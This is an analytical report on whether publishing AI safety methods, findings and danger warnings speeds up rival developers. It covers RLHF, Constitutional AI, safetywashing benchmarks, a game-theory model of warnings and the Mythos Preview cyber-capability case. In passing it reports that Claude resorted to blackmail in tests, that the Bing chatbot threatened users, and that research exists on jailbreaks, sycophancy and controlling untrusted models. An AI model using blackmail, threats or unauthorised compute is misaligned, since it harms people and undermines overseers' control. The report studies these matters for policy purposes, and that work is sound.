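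His critics replied that RLHF was the main difference between ChatGPT and earlier models that had attracted far less attention. One of them estimated that ChatGPT, mostly because of RLHF, had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and blamed it for a race between Google and Microsoft. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, disputes the claim that others would soon have done the same work. It argues that obvious ideas can go unused for years because few researchers work at the frontier. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning. A small group of hobbyists knew the technique a few years before developers began training models to use it.

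Conjecture also argues that a small early gain has large effects later because AI progress is exponential. This is only partly right. If capability doubles every year, a one-off gain of 2% brings every later milestone forward by the same ten days or so. The lead grows only if the gain also speeds up progress, for instance by attracting investment, so the critics' case depends on that investment.

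The two sides' estimates were closer than their rhetoric suggested. The $10 billion was 2–5% of the critic's estimate of total AI investment in 2023, and Christiano was willing to accept a figure of that size. He guessed that without ChatGPT's release, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. The critic guessed eight to sixteen weeks, and was more worried about the number of companies joining the race. These guesses cover ChatGPT as a whole, so RLHF's share must be smaller.

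Several kinds of evidence could narrow the disagreement further.

A fair comparison would test Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well. In a partial comparison by Ouyang and colleagues, contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a model of the same size trained only by imitation, the first step of InstructGPT's training. That gap is substantial, but InstructGPT had also learned from rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts. A fair comparison would spend the same labelling budget on more answers to imitate. It should measure the worst answers as well as the average ones, because a single abusive reply can stop a company from releasing a product.

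In February 2023, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that soon produced threats and insults. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If they were right, the episode suggests that training a model only to imitate text was not good enough for a public product. Other observers thought Microsoft had used poor data. Microsoft's training records would help show which explanation is right.

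Evidence of independent invention would help to estimate when the method would have appeared without the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. They cite work on learning from human ratings and rankings that goes back to 2011, and they describe their algorithm as following the same basic approach as two earlier papers. But the early adopters were hardly independent, since DeepMind staff had co-written the 2017 paper and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. A dated prototype from a team with no such ties would be stronger evidence than any number of later adopters.

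Finally, board papers and budgets from late 2022 could show what Google and Microsoft were reacting to. The journalist Karen Hao reports that Google's leaders refused to pool their computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. Her account supports the view that ChatGPT set off a race, but doesn't show that RLHF was the reason.

On present evidence, RLHF probably brought a popular chatbot forward by months rather than years. Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA, in early 2022, so most of the other ingredients were in place. The size of this speedup matters more for judging the pace of AI development than for judging OpenAI's lead, because OpenAI had about a year's start with RLHF regardless of how soon others would have invented it.

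### Constitutional AI and rewards for each step

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, replaces much of the human feedback in RLHF with feedback from a model. Anthropic's researchers wrote a short list of principles. A model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against a principle and rewrote them. The researchers trained the model on the rewritten answers. The model then compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and the researchers used these comparisons instead of human judgements about harm to train a reward model.

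Anthropic, an American company that sells access to its models, used the method in Claude. In December 2024, two years after the paper, the Chinese developer DeepSeek wrote in its technical report on DeepSeek-V3 that it had also used a "constitutional AI approach". For questions without a checkable answer, the model voted on the quality of answers, and DeepSeek used the votes as feedback. DeepSeek credited this with better results on subjective tests. Anthropic's safety method had thus helped a competitor that gives its models away.

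The size of that help is unknown because DeepSeek did not report how the model would have performed without the method. DeepSeek also seems to have used the method to improve answers in general rather than to prevent harm, and using models to judge models was a fairly obvious way to save on contractors. A citation shows that a developer knew of a method and found the name useful, and it gives a latest possible date for adoption, but it doesn't show that the developer needed the paper.

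Reward models that grade each step of a solution are a harder case. The safety argument for them is that a model rewarded only for its final answers may reach them through reasoning that people would not endorse. DeepMind tested the idea on school mathematics in 2022. For OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (May 2023), people marked individual steps in a model's solutions as right or wrong. Choosing from many attempts at each problem, a reward model trained on these marks selected a correct solution 78% of the time, compared with 72% for one trained on final answers. OpenAI published 800,000 of the marks.

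Sixteen months later OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, which works through a long series of steps before it answers. OpenAI has not described o1's training in enough detail to show whether it grew out of the earlier paper. DeepSeek built its own reasoning model, R1, by rewarding mainly correct final answers. Its report on R1 lists step-by-step reward models among its unsuccessful attempts, partly because it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is right. So a developer could build a reasoning model without the safety method. The OpenAI paper helped much less than the resemblance between its method and step-by-step reasoning suggests. It may have drawn attention to training on reasoning, and DeepSeek tested R1 on a set of 500 problems that came from it.

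### What safety training costs a model

Developers adopt a safety method more readily if it doesn't make their models worse at other things. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines this part of the alignment tax for reasoning models as how much a model's reasoning performance drops after safety training, or zero if it doesn't drop.

InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, a loss known as an "alignment tax". Ouyang and colleagues removed most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning. The model then beat GPT-3 on one of the tests, though it still lagged on others. The researchers warned that developers might not adopt a technique with a high alignment tax.

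Anthropic's RLHF study of April 2022 found that the alignment tax depended on model size. Small models did much worse on standard tests after the training, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better when tested without examples in the prompt. This improvement is sometimes called an alignment bonus. If the pattern holds generally, the developers with the largest models have the least reason to avoid safety training.

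Later results show that size is not the only thing that matters. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) tested two models of similar size with alignment at strength 0 and at strength 2:

| Test (score in %) | Llama 3.1 8B: strength 0 | Llama 3.1 8B: strength 2 | Qwen2.5 7B: strength 0 | Qwen2.5 7B: strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 59.8 | 60.0 | 71.4 | 69.3 |
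| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 57.0 | 54.7 | 82.2 | 65.5 |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 54.3 | 61.1 | 56.4 | 61.1 |

The same method lowered one model's mathematics score by 2 points and the other's by 17. An analyst therefore can't measure the loss in one developer's model and assume that its rivals' models would lose the same.

Reasoning models have revived the problem. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets. The dataset that made the model safer also did more damage to its general abilities. The survey defines the tax as inevitable, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's bonus. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces much of the damage to safety examples written in a style unlike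 the model's own. On one dataset, rewriting the examples to match the model improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% over ordinary training, and as few as ten examples were enough to make a model refuse harmful requests.

If mismatched examples are the main cause of the tax, developers can remove much of it by fixing their training. A published fix is most useful to developers whose models still show the tax. These are probably smaller companies and others that adapt open-weight models, since frontier developers have had strong reasons to solve the problem privately. But most public measurements come from small models, so nobody outside the frontier developers knows how large the tax is in frontier models.

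### Dating adoption and pricing the benefit

An analyst can trace any method in five steps.

1. Date the publication. Record separately when the idea, a working demonstration and a full recipe appeared, because the choice can change a lag from one year to almost six.
2. Find each developer's first use. Search its technical reports, model documentation and staff papers, and note whether the method went into a research model or a product. If a developer says nothing, write "unknown" rather than "not used".
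3. Subtract the first date from the second to get the lag.
4. Look for an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of the training and measures what changes. Use it to estimate what the method is worth to a developer per month.
5. Estimate when each developer would have adopted the method if nobody had published it. Look for parallel projects at other organisations, and give a range.

The ablation has to compare the method with the next best alternative. In InstructGPT's most famous result, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF beat a model more than a hundred times its size. A developer without RLHF would have tried to get the same effect by paying people to write more answers for the model to imitate, not by building a giant model. The replacement cost of RLHF is therefore the price of enough such answers to close the remaining gap, which is far lower than the cost of a hundredfold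 increase in scale.

A developer's gain is the value per month multiplied by the number of months the publication brought adoption forward. Suppose a university publishes a method in month 0. The figures below are invented.

| Developer | First use | First use without the paper | Months gained | Value per month | Gain | Relative shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Month 3 | Month 15 | 12 | $1 million | $12 million | −$3 million |
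| Follower | Month 9 | Month 27 | 18 | $1 million | $18 million | +$6 million |
| Open-weight | Month 12 | Month 36 | 24 | $0.5 million | $12 million | −$3 million |

The leader adopts the method first but loses ground, because it would otherwise soon have invented the method and had it to itself for a year. An analyst who looked only at lags would have picked the wrong winner. But the result is sensitive to the estimated dates. If the follower would have caught up by month 21 instead of month 27, all three gains would be $12 million and every relative shift would be zero. An analyst should therefore report the range of shifts across the plausible dates, not just the middle estimate.

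The procedure works less well when developers withhold their methods, as they increasingly do. Staff who change jobs can also carry a technique to a new employer years before any report mentions it. Changes of name also make methods harder to trace. Direct preference optimisation, a popular descendant of RLHF, trains a model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used it for an early chat model in January 2024. Whether that counts as adopting RLHF depends on how the analyst defines RLHF, which should be decided before the search.

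### Screening research for links to general ability

A funder with a hundred applications needs a quicker check than tracing. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tested whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. The paper's title refers to presenting ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This gave each model a single capabilities score, which captured about 71% of the variation in test scores. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capabilities ranking. A correlation of 1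 means that the two rankings agree perfectly, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that they are opposite. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI (QuALITY) | 0.89 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
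| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Matching confidence to accuracy (RMS calibration error) | 0.20 |
| Resisting tricks written by people to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
| Not simply agreeing with the user (sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capabilities tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of safety benchmarks largely track general ability. They especially criticize research on supervising AI systems that outperform people, because they think the label has come to be used for work that rewards individual reasoning steps and improves mathematics scores.

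The screen would have flagged RLHF, whose purpose is to produce answers that people prefer, and RLHF turned out to be commercially valuable. But *Safetywashing* measures benchmarks, not methods. A high correlation means that more capable models tend to score better, but a method that raises the safety score doesn't necessarily make a model more capable. For example, across the chat models in the study, accuracy has a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score, which measures how good a model's probability estimates are. Yet a researcher can improve a single model's Brier score just by correcting its overconfidence, which leaves its answers unchanged.

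A safety property that correlates weakly with a model's general ability may still give the developer a competitive advantage. Resistance to jailbreaks (tricks that bypass safeguards) is one such property, and it may let a developer release a powerful model months earlier or win a cautious customer.

The correlations also depend on which models and tests are sampled. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and a misalignment measure in 21 models, but 0.07 in 19 newer ones. Across all 40 it was −0.16, with enough uncertainty that −0.45 could still be right. Within individual companies the correlation averaged close to zero, so some of the pattern may reflect differences between companies rather than an effect of capability. The jailbreak test could not distinguish among 11 of the 22 models tested because they refused every request. *What AI Benchmarks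 Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same capability usually rank models alike, whereas tests that share a safety label, such as "refusal" or "bias", often do not. A project could therefore pass the screen with one refusal test and fail it with another.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) would turn the screen into a funding rule, with a fund paying only for projects whose correlation with capabilities is below a fixed threshold. The screen is not reliable enough for that, because applicants could choose whichever benchmark gave them a low correlation, and Ren and colleagues already warn that researchers present capabilities work as safety work to please funders. A high correlation is better treated as a reason to ask for an experiment that applies the method to one fixed model and measures the model's safety and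 general ability before and after. If only safety improves, the method probably does little to speed up capabilities directly, though it may still help a developer sell the model.

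## Tracing published findings and danger warnings

Developers can benefit from a safety finding without building anything from it. When DeepSeek reported that step-by-step reward models had not worked for R1, other companies could drop similar plans, and their technical reports will not list the experiments they skipped. Findings are therefore harder to trace than methods. Warnings about dangerous models are even harder to trace, because rivals learn both that a danger exists and that someone has built a model capable of causing it.

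### What a developer gives away and what it gets back

A developer that publishes a finding saves its rivals the cost of running the same experiments. It may also embarrass itself or help attackers get around its safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had resorted to blackmail in tests. Many news articles then criticized Claude, and some people in AI safety complained that the press was punishing a company for its openness.

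*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives further reasons for keeping safety research private. Some of this research makes models more capable as well as safer, so publishing it would help competitors and might help foreign governments. Researchers may also want to avoid the effort of writing a paper.

Publishing benefits the developer too. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), notes that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because papers build their reputations. Publishing also lets managers compare in-house work with outside standards, and it brings the company prestige. The company still keeps a head start, since rivals need time to copy even a fully published idea.

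### Openness about what?

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, was mainly interested in how openness affects the world, which he thought depended on what developers share.

Sharing algorithms and source code makes a race closer. Developers would then differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them could build something near the state of the art. Suppose a safeguard takes six months to build and test once the rest of the system works. A developer with a year's lead can finish it and still be ahead, but one with a month's lead would have to let a less careful rival overtake it while it did the work. A close race also rules out safeguards that make an AI slower or less capable.

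Openness about safety techniques seemed "unambiguously good" to Bostrom, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. He thought outsiders might be especially useful in safety work, because developers get less objective feedback on whether a system is safe than on whether it works, and so can fool themselves more easily. He also favoured openness about goals, since a rival that expects to share in the benefits has less reason to rush. Openness about capabilities lets governments and the public prepare better, but developers may race harder once they know how they compare with rivals.

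Early in a race, a developer loses little by being open, because most of the information would spread anyway before the dangerous stage. It could start open and stop sharing later. But if everyone knows it can do that, no one can treat its early openness as a guarantee that it will share the final result.

Bostrom wrote when the leading developers still published much of their work, and he called his conclusions tentative. His condition on safety techniques has since proved hard to meet, because RLHF turned out to be a way of making products. His scheme also doesn't settle whether developers should share danger warnings. He wants them to share information about risk but is undecided about information on capabilities, and a danger warning contains both.

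### Research behind closed doors

Some people in AI safety worry that developers hoard safety research for commercial gain. A developer might keep a technique to itself so it can advertise the safest product, or because it hopes regulators will demand something only it can do. Its rivals would then build more powerful models without the technique, and safety teams at different companies would waste time on the same problems.

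Frontier developers keep some safety research internal. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of OpenAI's safety work was unpublished. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules, placing a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and requiring researchers to convince several staff members before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. Similarly, Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) found that self-driving car companies hold back crash data partly because they see safety knowledge as a competitive edge.

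Developers' motives for withholding safety research are mostly conjecture. Google DeepMind's embargo covers commercially sensitive papers in general, and nobody outside the company knows how many safety papers it has delayed. Even people who argue that developers hoard safety research think most unpublished work has dull explanations, such as the time it takes to write up a small result. Anthropic staff have said they are largely free to publish but weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort. No public evidence shows a developer withholding a technique that would have made a rival's model much safer.

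Hoarding the most important research may also be unprofitable. Customers pay for fewer everyday mistakes but not for preventing rare catastrophes, so developers should be more tempted to hoard research on everyday reliability than research on catastrophic risk. The two kinds of research overlap, however. A method that stops an AI agent from using computing power without permission saves a customer money now and might prevent something far worse later.

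A developer could test the hoarding argument on its own research by measuring the delay between when each finding was ready internally and when it was published. If the developer withholds findings for commercial reasons, the delay should be longer for findings that improve products. Outsiders can run a weaker test on papers that identify the model studied, because an old model suggests a long delay.

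Developers can also share findings with one another without publishing them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, exists partly to help them do this within the limits of antitrust law. Its full sharing agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how much its members share. Small developers and universities that aren't members wouldn't receive these findings, so sharing a finding privately probably shifts more advantage towards the largest developers than publishing it does.

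### Counting what developers publish

Publication counts are the easiest evidence to collect, but different counts rank the developers differently. Arb Research lists notable safety papers and posts from 2025. The conference figures are the earlier counts of papers with at least one author from the developer, and their latest update includes two of the three leading conferences of 2026. The grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts assess nine companies.

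| Measure | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 | 51 | 107 | 74 | not available |
| Arb Research's list, 2025 | 21 | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| Information-sharing grade, July 2026 | B+ | B− | B− | D+ |

Anthropic ranks last of the three frontier developers in the first row and first in the second. It publishes much of its work on its own websites, which a conference count misses. Another tally covered developers' websites and showed that safety made up a falling share of Anthropic's posts, but it left out a separate blog that carries much of the company's alignment research. The grade instead covers matters such as whether a company discloses the instructions it gives its models, reports serious incidents and supports safety laws.

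Errors can also greatly change a count. Delaney and colleagues looked for papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. IAPS, the think tank that published the study, first announced 61 papers, but the total rose to 80 after the researchers found a fault in their code.

Of those 80 papers, 39% were about making better use of human feedback and 24% were about interpretability, the study of models' inner workings. Only one involved deliberately building a misaligned model to study it, and none dealt with controlling a model that its developer cannot trust. Human feedback was the largest category even though research on it is so useful in products, which suggests that commercial secrecy does not decide what gets published. However, developers may have done much more of this research and published only part of it.

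Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI. The leading companies' research concentrated on work done before a model's release, such as alignment and testing. Rivals therefore learn relatively little from these papers about what goes wrong once millions of people use a model, which is the knowledge they would find hardest to get themselves.

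Counting papers does not show who benefits from them. One result that saves a rival six months of work may shift competitive advantage more than ten papers that everyone ignores. Counts are mainly useful for spotting changes in what one developer publishes, provided the counting method stays the same. If a developer suddenly publishes less on one topic, that is a reason to ask its staff why.

### When a warning speeds up a rival

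*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer, the "sender," that discovers solid evidence that its own AI system is dangerous and can either publish it or stay silent. A warning lets defenders, such as companies whose software has flaws, protect themselves. A rival also learns from the warning that the danger is real, and may conclude that the sender is ahead.

The rival then keeps to its planned pace or speeds up, which Ding calls pursuit. Two considerations pull against each other. A confirmed danger makes rushing riskier for the rival too, because an accident would harm the whole industry. But if the sender has made a breakthrough and its lead is still within reach, catching up quickly is worth more. (If the lead were beyond reach, the news would discourage the rival instead.)

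The model has six main quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that a developer with a dangerous finding has also made a breakthrough | 0.6 |
| u | How likely the rival must think a breakthrough is before pursuit pays | 0.4 |
| K_L | What pursuit costs a sender without a breakthrough | 1 |
| K_H | What pursuit costs a sender with a breakthrough | 2 |
| C | The highest possible cost of preparing a warning; the actual cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to C | 5 |
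| b | The sender's reward for warning: less risk of an accident, plus any outside payment or publicity | 1.4 |

Senders with a breakthrough have more to lose from pursuit, so they stay silent more often. This keeps the rival uncertain whether to pursue. If the rival never pursued, all senders would warn equally often, and a warning would mean a 60% chance of a breakthrough. Pursuit is worthwhile above 40%, so the rival would want to pursue. If it always pursued, a sender with a breakthrough would lose 2 to gain 1.4 by warning, so it would never warn. Warnings would then come only from senders without a breakthrough, and pursuit would be pointless.

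The equilibrium lies in between. The rival pursues just often enough to silence some of the advanced senders, until a warning means exactly a 40% chance of a breakthrough and the rival is indifferent. The chance of pursuit is b divided by a threshold, b†, or 100% if the reward is above the threshold:

b† = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) / (q − u)

b† = 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1) / 0.2 = 2.8

With a reward of 1.4, the chance of pursuit is 1.4 / 2.8, or 50%. A sender warns if the reward minus the expected cost of pursuit exceeds its cost of preparing the warning. For a sender with a breakthrough, that difference is 1.4 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.4. Preparation costs are spread evenly between 0 and 5, so 0.4 / 5, or 8%, of such senders warn.

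Suppose a government or a charity now adds a payment for reporting that raises the reward to 2.1:

| | Reward 1.4 | Reward 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Senders with a breakthrough who warn | 8% | 12% |
| Other senders who warn | 18% | 27% |
| All senders who warn | 12% | 18% |
| Rival's belief that the sender has a breakthrough | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance that a warning triggers pursuit | 50% | 75% |
| Chance that a dangerous finding leads to a warning and then pursuit | 6% | 13.5% |

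The reward and the number of warnings both rise by half, but pursuit more than doubles. An analyst who examined the published warnings would notice nothing wrong, because they are as accurate as before and come from the same mix of developers. The analyst would have to look at what the rival does to see the extra competition.

The belief stays constant only if there is a single rival with a fixed threshold. Ding shows that if rivals differ in how burdensome they find it to speed up, the belief rises somewhat with the reward. The rise in both warnings and pursuit holds more generally.

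### Confidential reports and the risk of an accident

Suppose the sender can instead report in confidence to defenders, without the rival finding out. A confidential report reaches fewer defenders, so let its reward be 1.2, compared with 1.4 for a public warning. The sender now gives up only 0.2 by avoiding publicity. If the rival still pursued after 50% of public warnings, every sender with a breakthrough would report in confidence, and the rival would have no reason to react to public warnings. In equilibrium, the chance that the rival pursues after a public warning falls from 50% to 10%, which is 0.2 divided by K_H.

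About half of the advanced senders who report now do so in confidence, and the share of all dangerous findings that reach defenders rises from 12% to 25%. The rival's belief after a public warning is still 0.4. These results assume that confidential reports never leak and that some developers continue to warn in public, but the model also has an equilibrium in which no developer warns in public.

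A warning makes an accident less likely only if defenders reduce the risk by more than pursuit increases it. In Ding's illustration, a warning lets defenders cut the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, while pursuit adds 4. With these figures, a warning in the example without a confidential channel lowers the risk by 1 point on average when the chance of pursuit is 50%, and by nothing when it is 75%. The payment therefore increases the number of warnings by half but removes their whole benefit. The safest reward would be 1.05, because too many developers stay silent at lower rewards, and the harm from extra pursuit outweighs the benefit of extra warnings at higher ones.

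Ding also proves that if a sender's only reward is a lower risk of an accident, voluntary warnings always reduce that risk, even when they provoke pursuit. The sender would suffer from the accident too, so it would have no reason to publish a warning that made one more likely. The guarantee can fail if the sender has other reasons to warn, such as a subsidy, legal protection or good publicity, or if the warning protects the sender's own customers while pursuit endangers other people.

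Ding derives all this from assumptions rather than data. Real warnings tend to reveal more than those in the model, because developers often publish test scores alongside them. The model is most useful for directing an analyst's attention to the rival's behaviour after a warning and to the findings that never became public.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had built a model too dangerous to release. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security.

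Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to defenders first. The launch partners were three cloud providers (Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services), four hardware makers (Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom), two security companies (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that about 150 more organisations would join.

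Anthropic gave two main reasons for holding the model back. Other developers, perhaps less careful ones, would soon have similar models, so defenders needed time to repair their software. Anthropic also couldn't yet reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs, and wanted to refine its safeguards on a less powerful model first.

Early access let Google and Microsoft, which build their own AI models, secure their products before the public knew about the flaws. OpenAI was not among the named partners. Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model for a time, but it showed the model's abilities to some of the world's largest technology companies, which would have to pay for it once the free use ran out.

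A week later, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests from security professionals and can analyse software without its source code. OpenAI also opened its access programme to thousands of vetted individuals and hundreds of teams. The programmer Willison (2026) linked to the post on a blog and called the model "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos". OpenAI followed GPT-5.4-Cyber with GPT-5.5-Cyber, for a smaller group of highly vetted defenders.

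OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed Anthropic's presentation as "fear-based marketing", according to Ding. The danger seems to have been at least partly real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests and put Mythos roughly 7 months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The tests mostly measured how well models exploit known flaws, and the evidence on finding new ones was weaker. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations in May were 262% above their 2025 level, but free use of the model had also allowed a lot of extra searching. Mythos found a single minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software.

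An accurate warning can also promote the company that issues it. If publicity was part of Anthropic's reward, Ding's guarantee does not apply, and the warning could have raised the overall risk even though it was accurate and helped defenders.

### Did the warning speed OpenAI up?

Most of what OpenAI announced was already under way, although the order of events suggests that it was responding to Anthropic. OpenAI had launched the access programme on 5 February (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). On the same day, Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's scores on cybersecurity tests had risen from 27% to 76% in late 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros*, 2026). GPT-5.4 came out on 5 March (VPN Central, *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber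 for vetted defenders*, 2026).

A week is very little time to adapt, test and launch a model, so OpenAI had probably begun before 7 April, though it could still have brought the announcement forward or enlarged the programme. The order of events also doesn't show that Anthropic was the leader, because the same reasoning would make Project Glasswing a response to OpenAI's programme of two months earlier.

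There is better evidence that rivals respond to news of progress in general. Ding cites OpenAI's statement that rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere led it to start a project within days on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. But the rumours contained no warning of danger that might have made OpenAI hesitate.

### Keeping an event log

An analyst measuring pursuit needs a log of many warnings and what rivals did after each. The log for this case might begin as follows.

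| Date (2026) | Event | Provisional label |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI rates GPT-5.3-Codex "high" for cyber risk and starts its access programme | Warning and defensive access |
| 5 March | OpenAI releases GPT-5.4 | Capability release before Anthropic's warning |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing | Warning and defensive access |
| 14 April | OpenAI announces GPT-5.4-Cyber and widens access | Mostly defensive access, some new capability |
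| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations | Defensive access |

The labels matter because only a push for more capable models counts as pursuit in Ding's sense. Giving vetted defenders a more permissive version of an existing model may reduce the risk. GPT-5.4-Cyber is hard to classify because it involves both. Two people should label such cases independently before comparing their labels.

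For each warning, the log should also state what rivals could learn from it. Anthropic published test scores with its warning, so OpenAI did not have to infer Anthropic's progress from the danger alone. The log should include leaks too, since a rival may have reacted before the official date.

The analyst then needs each rival's release schedule as it stood before the warning. Announced plans, orders for computing power and the usual gap between releases help establish it. The analyst should log the expected date before anyone looks up the actual one, so that hindsight doesn't influence the estimate. GPT-5.4 appeared 28 days after GPT-5.3-Codex, and GPT-5.4-Cyber appeared 40 days after GPT-5.4. These gaps show no sign of hurry, but two gaps between different kinds of model are weak evidence.

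Many cases together give stronger evidence than one. Suppose a developer's releases normally fall within about two weeks of the expected date. A single release that comes two weeks early after a warning is weak evidence that the warning sped it up. If releases came two weeks early on average after ten separate warnings, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The analyst could then estimate the value of the time gained in the same way as for a method. The developer that sent the warning may have a negative gain, and a third developer that neither warned nor sped up may lose ground to both.

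The biggest difficulty in tracing a warning's effect is ruling out common causes. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that the dangerous skills came from general improvements in the model rather than from training it specifically to hack. Other developers were working on the same improvements, so their models would have gained similar skills at about the same time without any warning. Epoch AI's trend offers a partial check. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's next main model, was about 3 months ahead of that trend on cybersecurity, with a range of 1 to 5 months. If OpenAI's progress in other fields was no faster than usual, a targeted push would be more likely. Even then, the push may not have started with the warning, because OpenAI had been working on cybersecurity for years.

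Governments also affect release dates. In June, days after Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a safeguarded successor to Mythos Preview, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it. The Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. Release dates since then partly reflect officials' decisions, so training start dates would be better evidence if developers disclosed them.

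The log also contains only the warnings that developers chose to publish. If the most advanced developers stay silent, as Ding's model predicts, the published cases will understate how strongly rivals would react to a typical dangerous finding. In the worked example, a rival pursues after half of voluntary warnings but would pursue every time if developers had to publish all their dangerous findings. Ding proposes comparing public warnings with an outside body's confidential records of every evaluation. Without such records, an analyst can at least ask developers how many dangerous findings they made in a year and how many they published.

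## Tracing the people that safety programmes train

A grant that trains researchers can help one company at its rivals' expense more directly than a grant that pays for a paper, because a researcher works for only one developer at a time, while every developer can read a published paper. People are also easier to trace than ideas, because most say publicly where they work. It is much harder to find out where they would have worked without the training.

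### What a developer gains from someone else's programme

The largest safety training programme is MATS, a mentoring programme that had trained 446 people by the start of 2026. Each fellow in its summer 2026 cohort got a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and twelve weeks of housing, meals and travel. About three quarters of fellows go on to a funded extension of six to twelve months. Charities, including Coefficient Giving, pay for most of this.

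A developer that hires a fellow gets someone the programme has already screened. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, according to MATS (2026). Language models graded the applications and cut the largest track to about 600 people, whom the mentors then ranked. About 120 applicants got offers. By the time fellows look for a job, they have also learned to do safety research at a charity's expense, and have often written a paper.

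Developers whose staff act as mentors gain more than other developers, because a mentor watches a possible recruit work for about three months, while other employers see a CV and perhaps a paper. MATS's *Anthropic* page lists eleven Anthropic researchers who share one application form and supervise projects together. According to the page, their fellows often end up at Anthropic, OpenAI or Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control models that cannot be trusted.

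That matters because of how safety teams hire. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who put more weight on having worked with a candidate, or on a recommendation from a trusted colleague, than on credentials, interviews or publications. Senior researchers have little time for supervision, and a bad hire wastes it. These are interviewees' impressions, not measurements, but the alumni give a similar account. When MATS asked them in 2025 how the programme had helped, 32 named better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills and a stronger CV are useful to whichever employer hires the fellow, but what a mentor learns privately about a fellow is useful mainly to the mentor's own employer.

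### Programmes that developers run themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI also run their own fellowships. The table compares these programmes with MATS and Astra, a fellowship run by Constellation, a non-profit research centre in Berkeley.

| Programme | Who pays | Mentors | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
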